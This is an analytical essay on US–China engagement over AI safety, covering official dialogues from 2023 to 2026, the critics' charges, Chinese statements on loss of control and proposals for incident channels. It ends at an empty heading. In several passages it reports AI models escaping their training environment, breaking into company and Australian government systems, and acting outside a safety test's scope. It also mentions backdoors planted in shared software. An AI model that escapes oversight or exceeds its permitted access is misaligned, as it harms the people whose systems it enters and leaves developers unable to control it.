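# How AI safety researchers defend engagement with China, and how well their replies meet the critics

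## What engagement means, who defends it and what the critics say

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and they compete openly over the technology. Since about 2023, a loose group of researchers, China specialists and former officials has argued that the two countries should still talk to each other about the dangers of AI. National-security critics reply that such talk is naive or helps a rival. In this debate, "engagement" means any deliberate contact with Chinese officials, scientists or firms about AI risk, from a single meeting to joint research.

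The danger defenders raise most often is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. It concerns mainly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Smaller failures of this kind have already happened in the United States and China. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists several from the summer of 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's models escaped their training environment, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the intended scope of a safety test.

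### Forms of engagement

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means talks between governments. Track 1.5 means unofficial talks with some officials present, usually in a private capacity, and Track II means unofficial talks between private experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists meet and issue joint statements, are Track II. Only Track I talks can commit a government to anything, but participants in unofficial talks can speak more candidly. The line between official and unofficial is less clear on the Chinese side, where many of the private experts work for state universities and institutes.

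A separate distinction is between coordination and collaboration. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, define coordination as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration as pursuing shared goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about AI. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They admit that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful because coordination requires the parties to exchange very little.

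The distinctions matter because critics who object to one form of engagement often end up arguing against another. An incident channel is an agreed line and procedure by which two governments notify each other of a serious AI incident. It carries only warnings, whereas a shared laboratory transfers methods, code and good engineering habits, so an objection to the laboratory may not apply to the channel at all. Verification, which means checking a claim or a promise by technical means or inspection, falls somewhere between the two. It requires more access than an incident channel does, and joint research on how to verify is itself collaboration.

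Most contact between the United States and China on AI doesn't involve governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Ties between companies and China go back further. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, and in 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. So even if a government refused every official meeting, a great deal of engagement would continue in the areas it supervises least.

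### Official contact, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. In May 2024 their officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva. More rounds were planned, but none took place under Biden.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the agreement also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House summary at the time was narrower. On other military uses of AI, it recorded only that the leaders stressed the need for prudence and responsibility.

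At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed to resume talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the negotiators to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

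On 20 September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the two sides left out export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who discuss AI incidents also negotiate tariffs, which gives critics who fear that Beijing will trade safety talks for something else a reason for concern. A person close to the Chinese negotiating team told the state-affiliated commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that the first session's schedule had been very tight and that specifics would wait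 until November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The primary American document, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a bilateral channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text is nearly identical apart from the name of the technology and one preposition. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version as setting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version as setting it "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November as the date. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up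 work on military crisis communications.

As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether that next exchange took place. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still due and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still carried a caption describing the round as set for November. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting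 itself as the exchange, but that is a guess.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, though a cabinet secretary's description on television is weaker evidence than an agreed text. The leaders were further apart on civilian AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

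### The defenders

The defenders come from several fields, though people often call them all "AI safety researchers". Some are technical safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliable and controllable. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped to found modern machine learning. Others are AI governance researchers, who study rules and institutions: Oliver Guest, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are China analysts. Others, such as Jay Kimmel, are former diplomats.

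The defenders of engagement have expertise on different questions. Bengio can explain how a model might escape its developers and which safety techniques would also help an engineer build a stronger one, but that expertise gives him no special insight into whether a Chinese ministry will respond when contacted. The analysts and diplomats are better sources on that, and on what Chinese officials mean by "safety". Many of the fullest replies to the critics come from them and from the governance researchers.

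The groups do overlap. Bengio, Siddiqui, Trager and Singer all co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which has 22 authors and is unusually guarded in its defence of engagement. It opens with reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before. Some risks cross borders, and no country can manage them alone. A country with a safety device may gain if its enemy has it too, which is why the United States described the basic design of its nuclear-weapon locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Rivals also cooperate to reduce uncertainty about each other's forces, or to share the cost of a project, as with the International Space Station. Most of the paper is about what could go wrong. Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of safety research carry the least risk, and they state that they do not investigate the specific benefits of working together in any of them. Their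 case for where collaboration is safest therefore still needs a separate argument that it is worth having.

Other defenders supply that argument, though their versions differ. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, state theirs in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Welch concedes that recent engagement has yielded little except frustration, but still wants Washington and Beijing to start building the channels they will need later. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed value the talks because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This reason holds even if the Chinese side is wholly insincere. The talks also give Beijing insight into Washington, as Beijing presumably knows.

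None of these arguments requires a defender to favour slowing AI down or going easy on Chinese firms. Bessent, who leads the talks, also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the same administration is pursuing both engagement and export controls.

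### The five charges

The case against engagement consists of five charges made by different people, and no critic makes all five in one place. The charges often concern China policy in general, with AI as one instance. They are independent, so a critic could drop any one and keep the rest.

One charge is that China's concern about AI is insincere, or means something other than what Western researchers take it to mean. David Sacks, a White House adviser on science and technology, comes closest to making this charge publicly. In September 2026 Sacks pointed out that China has no "doomer" groups campaigning for a pause in AI development, and took this as a sign that the American campaign is manufactured, as Siegel recounts in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (2026). Sacks was discussing American campaigners, not diplomacy, but the remark implies that if nobody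 in China is frightened, official Chinese talk of AI risk must serve some other end. The absence of such groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-party state has few independent pressure groups on any subject, whatever its officials believe in private. The charge that the words mean something different needs more care, because a Chinese official who speaks of AI safety may mean control of political content or social stability.

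Such suspicion is mutual. Sheehan has observed that Chinese state media have implied that American calls for AI safety are a way to dictate how other countries adopt the technology while American firms go unregulated. According to Siegel, Sheehan adds that each government sees a grand conspiracy in the other, although it knows its own side is a muddle of conflicting views.

The second charge, which could hold even if Beijing is sincere, is that China will not answer calls or will not keep its word. The first part comes from military hotlines, where Chinese officers have at times left American calls unanswered, and the second from the general record of agreements with Beijing. *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper on expectations for the September summit from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, raises a related doubt. It notes that the two governments published different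 accounts of what their leaders had said about Iran in Beijing. It adds that Trump had warned China several times against supporting Iran, yet China "appears set on testing the boundaries as much as possible". The passage is not about AI, but the worry easily extends to AI agreements, especially those that require China not to do something it could do in secret. It applies less to meetings, which require no promise.

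A third criticism is that help with safety strengthens a rival. The defenders have stated this point more exactly than the critics have. Bucknall and colleagues use the term capability externality for the extent to which a safety technique also makes an AI system more capable. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Developers wanted it partly to make models better behaved, but it also made them far more useful. Joint work might advance the whole frontier, including dangerous abilities, or it might help the country that is behind catch up. Much of AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones, so either kind of gain may end up in weapons. Critics call the result proliferation, which here means the spread of knowledge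 of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities.

The US House Select Committee on China, set up in 2023, has made a version of this charge against universities. In a 2024 report, *CCP on the Quad*, it argued that federally funded research with Chinese partners had helped China develop military technology. That argument concerns collaboration, mostly in fields other than AI safety, and gives little reason to oppose a hotline.

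The committee's report also supports the fourth charge, that exchanges leak secrets. Secrets can leak even if the safety technique itself is of no use to the other side. For instance, evaluators need knowledge of biological weapons to test whether a model could help someone build one, and a joint test may pass on that knowledge. In unintended capabilities disclosure, a government reveals how strong its AI is through the questions its experts ask or the failures they describe. Bucknall and colleagues add a risk closer to sabotage, that one party could plant a backdoor in software both have built. The charge can apply even to an incident channel, since a warning that a model has escaped reveals something about what the model can do.

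The last charge is that the talks themselves give Beijing time, status or concessions. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher made the general argument in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "No Substitute for Victory". They wrote that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it, and that diplomacy aimed at cooperation was breeding complacency. On this view, a dialogue does damage even when it goes well, because a government that values the next meeting will hesitate to do anything that might get it cancelled.

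The critics can cite Chinese sources to support their point about status. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Concessions are harder to identify. Beijing would most like to see export controls relaxed, but the September proposal left them out.

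## Whether China shares the fear of losing control of AI

When critics call Chinese concern about AI insincere, defenders of engagement reply that people in China also fear losing control of it and have said so in papers, speeches and regulations. This reply combines four claims: that leading Chinese scientists take loss of control seriously, that senior officials say they do, that the Chinese state has built institutions or written rules to deal with it, and that the concern would change what China does even when that means giving up something it wants.

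How much defenders of engagement have to prove about China's fear of losing control of AI depends on what they propose. An incident channel can work even if neither government believes the other is sincere, but an agreement to slow AI development would require Chinese leaders to give something up. There is plenty of evidence about what Chinese scientists and officials say, but very little about what they would be willing to give up.

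### What Chinese scientists have written

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute that developed one of China's first large language models. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental stopped machines from surpassing the human brain, and said he could not tell "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter Logogram, reports that in 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first long Chinese discussions of the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They attributed these risks to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to "uncontrollability of consciousness", which seems to have included a system's ability to evade its controllers.

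Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop developing models larger than GPT-4 for six months. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp.

Logogram's author is sympathetic but thinks some of this work is muddled. Huang and his co-authors recommended evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then called the same approach extremely difficult in the next paragraph. Huang has also called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, yet his own academy has not become a major producer of safety research.

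Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later but has put more resources behind it. His "AI-45° Law" is an aspiration that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would appear on a graph as a line rising at 45 degrees. The laboratory has produced much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. SafeWork-R1, its attempt to build a model that is safe by design, is less impressive. Logogram found no obvious fundamental difference between how it was trained and how leading laboratories already train their models.

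Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people used to think they would lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control" while the machines are still rudimentary. He was describing a real problem, neural networks that behave unreliably, and his main worry at the time was fraud using deepfakes. Anyone who counts him among the scientists who fear loss of control should make clear that he was not talking about a model escaping from its developers. Zhang also has some commercial reason to stress the danger, since he is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products.

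Other scientists express the fear more clearly. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there in July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). The headline quotes his warning that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed.

Logogram argues that these statements are probably not a performance for foreigners, because most are in Chinese and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Vanity is a likelier source of insincerity, since some experts may take up the subject to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. The evidence is also limited because Logogram picked these three men partly for being among the most vocal, so their views can't show how common the worry is among Chinese researchers.

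*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a rough idea of how far Western ideas about AI safety have spread in China. It covers 61 pieces from the Chinese press about four Western essays on superintelligent AI. In 85% of them the writers took no position on the essay's content, and many summarised it earnestly. The pieces on two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each. Chinese editors often removed political content. For example, one financial outlet published a nearly complete translation of a January essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

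A summary without a verdict doesn't show agreement, and readers of technology accounts don't represent the general public. The magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Chinese leaders who worry about losing control of AI are probably not responding to public pressure.

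### What officials have said

Senior Chinese officials have talked about human control of AI for several years. Foreign minister Wang Yi told reporters in March 2024 that AI must always stay under human control and become easier to interpret and predict. That July, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety at its Third Plenum. The call appears in a passage on public safety, alongside food, medicines, biosecurity and computer networks. This suggests that the committee saw AI as a hazard for regulators to manage, but doesn't show which hazard it had in mind. Premier Li Qiang told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that countries needed more agreement on how to balance development and security.

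Xi Jinping told the same conference a year later that AI should "always remain under human control", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He repeated the point in Washington in September. Channing Lee asked whose control this meant in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry.

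Two articles on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, show why Lee asks. Both discuss Xi's July speech, in which he compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, but they give different accounts of what worries him. On 19 July a staff commentator, in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained steadiness with examples of biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the misuse of personal data. Five days later, after OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) asked in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* who should take the blame if AI slips out of control. Zhong retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal, and wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

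Zhong's article is good evidence of concern because its readers are mainly Chinese officials and Party members, and Zhong had no need to impress them with Western thought experiments. The article is also useful propaganda. Zhong presented the break-in as proof that American policy pays too little attention to safety, and added that the right response was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI.

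The journal *Qiushi* went further on 16 November. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive it, according to a summary in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong forum post. Sheehan considers this the starkest warning about existential risk that such an authoritative Chinese publication has printed. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down. Even so, it is hard to keep arguing that Chinese officials don't know what Western researchers fear.

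The security services have other priorities. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Lee recounts that Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces might use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to turn people against each other, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. According to Reuters, Chen also named American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos, as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. Most of these threats involve people using AI against the Party. Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. None of these requires Chinese laboratories to slow down, and producing more domestic technology requires them to work faster.

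### The safety association and the rules for developers

China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain its origins. A small group of Chinese scientists began working on AI safety in the late 2010s. In 2023 several prominent Chinese figures attended the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park or signed an international statement on extinction risk, which made the topic more respectable in China. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, a well-connected group set out to create a Chinese one, which they launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew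 Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

This history supports the defenders on one point. The founders appear to be sincere, and they pushed the idea up through the system rather than being told to pursue it. The state's motives are less encouraging, since Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

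The association's design fits that reading. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and research groups under the industry ministry, and it lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number. It represents China abroad and advises the government. In mid-2025, unlike the British and American institutes, it showed few signs of testing models itself, and it imposed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its members do test models for problems ranging from answers that might hurt China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though outsiders can't always judge the quality of the work. The association's name is also a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

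Binding rules come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under its guidance, experts published an AI safety framework in September 2024 that contained China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. They wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. Reuters reported that the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". A third edition followed in September 2026. It warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Nicolas Miailhe, a Western campaigner for AI safety, praised it for naming loss of control and malicious use in an interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026).

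The language has grown sharper over the three editions, but the frameworks are guidance. Developers face stricter demands under two other measures. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the regulator, and the model must meet the regulator's standards, which are mostly about content. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by an agent, to intervene, and to recover afterwards. Reuters notes that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and leave the final decision with the user.

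Chinese rules for developers seem to come closest to the defenders' concern when they require companies to get better at stopping an agent, but a company can easily claim to have done that. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, as Anthropic has suggested. The United States has not adopted that idea either, so its absence in China is weak evidence of indifference.

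Chinese AI companies have a mixed record on safety. Lee writes that Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and that others later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. According to Lee, Chinese developers worry most about committing a political violation that could lose them future business.

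### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A translator of a document about AI has to decide whether the writer means AI systems that don't harm people, networks that hackers can't enter, or a state that its opponents can't disturb. The phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控) is just as ambiguous. It can be translated as "safe and controllable", which sounds like a goal that any Western laboratory would share, or as "secure and controllable", which can also mean technology whose supply foreigners can't cut off, or information that the Party can direct.

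In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, used this ambiguity to challenge Western researchers who had begun to write that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Scott Singer, for example, had cited a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers. Colville replied that a set of standards from the Cyberspace Administration was a better guide to what the signatories meant. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards, which the regulator had been working on since at least February 2024 and which took effect in November 2025.

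On paper, the standards resemble good practice elsewhere. Developers must assess risks, filter their training data and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe answers. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. An engineer in San Francisco would probably expect these questions to test whether the model helps with a bioweapon or deceives its testers.

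The standards list 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Colville examined sample questions that a body involved in the drafting had helped to write. They class support for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and the growth of democracy in Taiwan as undermining national unity. The effects show up in approved models. When Colville's team asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the Zhipu and DeepSeek chatbots named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but added a good deal of praise for government work. The rule can therefore be read either as an ordinary safety test or as a censorship exam that also covers some ordinary safety. A model could pass the political part and still be capable of breaking out of its test environment.

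Colville's objection seriously weakens the defenders' use of the 2024 pledge, because companies that promise *anquan* have promised very little until someone defines the word. It has less force against the regulator's safety frameworks, which describe an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. That is not a coded reference to Taiwan, whatever word the title uses. Colville does not deny this, and agrees that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

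It is therefore sensible to ignore the word in a Chinese policy text and look for the accident the text describes. The most vivid accounts of loss of control are in advisory frameworks, while the rules a developer must satisfy before launch are mainly about politics. The agent guidelines are a partial exception. Censorship may also have inadvertently made it easier for China to test for loss of control, since a regulator that already examines models before release could add a test for escape attempts without creating a new procedure. There is no evidence so far that the regulator plans to add one.

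### China's reaction to the 2026 slowdown calls

Chinese leaders got a chance to react to a demanding proposal on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted China to accept similar limits eventually. He also argued that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and that America should tighten export controls to keep its own lead in the meantime.

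Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fear-mongering", and critics of engagement took the word as Beijing's view of AI risk, but the context makes that doubtful. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Guo was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. He replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper good global governance. He was rejecting the idea that China is the danger, and in the quoted words he said nothing about whether AI itself might be dangerous.

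Chinese state media attacked the motives behind the essay. The Global Times called it a "Cold War script" and pointed out that news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market had appeared the day before. It also quoted with approval David Sacks, who had called the slowdown proposal regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by leading firms to write rules that keep out rivals.

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that officials and state media responded in September mainly by attacking the way Amodei talks about China, and barely touched the idea of slowing down. They argue that when an essay contains both a policy proposal and an attack on the Party, the Party will always answer the attack. Earlier, in June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had all said that safety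 might require slower development. Chinese newspapers covered some of this, and officials issued no rebuke. The comparison is rough, because Amodei's essay also called for limits on China and appeared less than two weeks before Xi's state visit. Still, it fits the treatment of his January essay, whose Chinese translators kept the warnings about AI and cut the criticism of the Party.

Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but not outright rejection. Some influential members of the policy community told them they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. This evidence is valuable, but critics can easily discount it because the speakers are anonymous and Chinese experts who talk to Carnegie are likely to be friendlier to foreign ideas than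 those who don't. Sheehan and Zhuang say that the wider community is in no way embracing a slowdown.

Other observers saw firmer opposition from China. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, wrote that the terms were the obstacle, because Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards. Neither remark settles how China would respond to a proposal it had helped to write.

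Less than two weeks after Guo spoke, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue. So it was wrong to conclude in mid-September that Beijing had ruled out all cooperation on safety. Xi's remark is also compatible with Guo's. Xi endorsed an aim that is easy to endorse, while Guo dismissed an argument that would have had China accept limits on its AI while America kept its lead. Neither offered to give anything up, and nor did Donald Trump, who said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

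### From shared concern to shared interest

Some of China's reluctance to slow AI development comes from confidence in the state. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggests that Beijing could simply pull the plug on a rogue AI, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. A government that believes this can take loss of control seriously and still consider it manageable. The belief looks shaky if a model has copied itself onto computers abroad, a possibility the Chinese regulator's own framework raises.

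The larger difficulty is that Chinese leaders have to weigh their fear of an accident against their fear of falling behind. Suppose they think that racing adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would do them harm *C*, and that slowing down alone would do them harm *B* by losing ground to the United States. If they simply weigh the expected losses, they will slow down alone only when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*. The scientists' papers and the *Qiushi* articles are evidence about *p* and *C*, because they show that Chinese experts and some officials think the danger is real and the harm could be enormous. They contain almost no evidence about *B*, and a leader who sincerely believes in the danger may keep racing because *B* is larger than *p* × *C*.

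Most signs suggest that *B* is large. The State Council's "AI+" programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Lee argues that the ministries responsible for growth and for political control have far more authority than the small community working on frontier risk, and finds little sign in public military doctrine that anyone favours restraint. The *Qiushi* commentator who explained Xi's horse described the official position as a balance, in which stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. Officials can cite this to justify either speed or caution.

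China has sometimes accepted large costs to deal with a danger it shares with other countries. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese leaders changed course on climate because they came to believe in climate change. He reasons that if they had cared only about energy security, they would not be working so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. He says AI safety will matter in Beijing once officials see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because China's climate policy also made it the world's largest maker of solar panels and electric cars, whereas no industry would obviously profit from training AI models more slowly.

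If America slowed down as well, and China could check that it had, *B* would shrink and a fairly modest fear of disaster would be enough for China to slow down. This weakens the common American argument, set out in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Whether China slows down depends partly on what America does, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about America.

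Deciding which country moves first is harder. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that Chinese policy has shifted between control and growth depending on how strong the leadership thinks China is, and that it favors growth when the leadership feels behind. Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow down depends on its lead over China. If both claims are right, each country is most willing to be careful when it is ahead, but they can't both be ahead at once.

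## Communication channels before a crisis

An incident channel doesn't require either country to slow its AI development, so it avoids the question of who slows down first. The case for setting one up in advance is that an AI system that goes wrong can do damage in another country within hours, and the people who find the damage may be unable to tell an accident from an attack and may assume it was an attack. Somebody in the country the system came from could correct that mistake if the two sides have already agreed whom to call and what to report. Officials can't make these arrangements in the middle of a crisis.

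Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, give a full version of this argument in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the Beijing summit of May 2026. The emergencies they consider include a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft and worldwide spread of a powerful model, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries.

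AI systems have already caused trouble across borders. EconoTimes recounts that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had learned of the breach only in September. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the three-month delay would have been much harder to explain.

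Officials could plausibly mistake such an event for an attack. An escaped agent may use stolen passwords and rented servers, as human hackers do, so investigators could trace an intrusion to an American company without learning whether anyone had ordered it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical failure. No case of this happening with AI is publicly known, and the argument draws heavily on military crises.

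The claim that nobody can improvise a channel is the weakest of the four steps. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, looked to the Cold War for a model, but Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev got through the crisis with letters, a radio broadcast and private meetings between Kennedy's brother and the Soviet ambassador. But they had thirteen days, and some messages took many hours to arrive. How much preparation matters depends on how fast an AI incident would unfold, and Ruhl thinks the two countries might sometimes have only minutes.

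The existing lines are too slow for that. In the same Lawfare article, Ruhl described the two publicly known lines, a Beijing–Washington hotline from 1998 and a telephone link between the militaries from 2008. Karson and Koh report that the military link needs 48 hours' notice before a call. They add that neither line has the specialist staff to explain an AI failure or judge how serious it is.

### An invented incident

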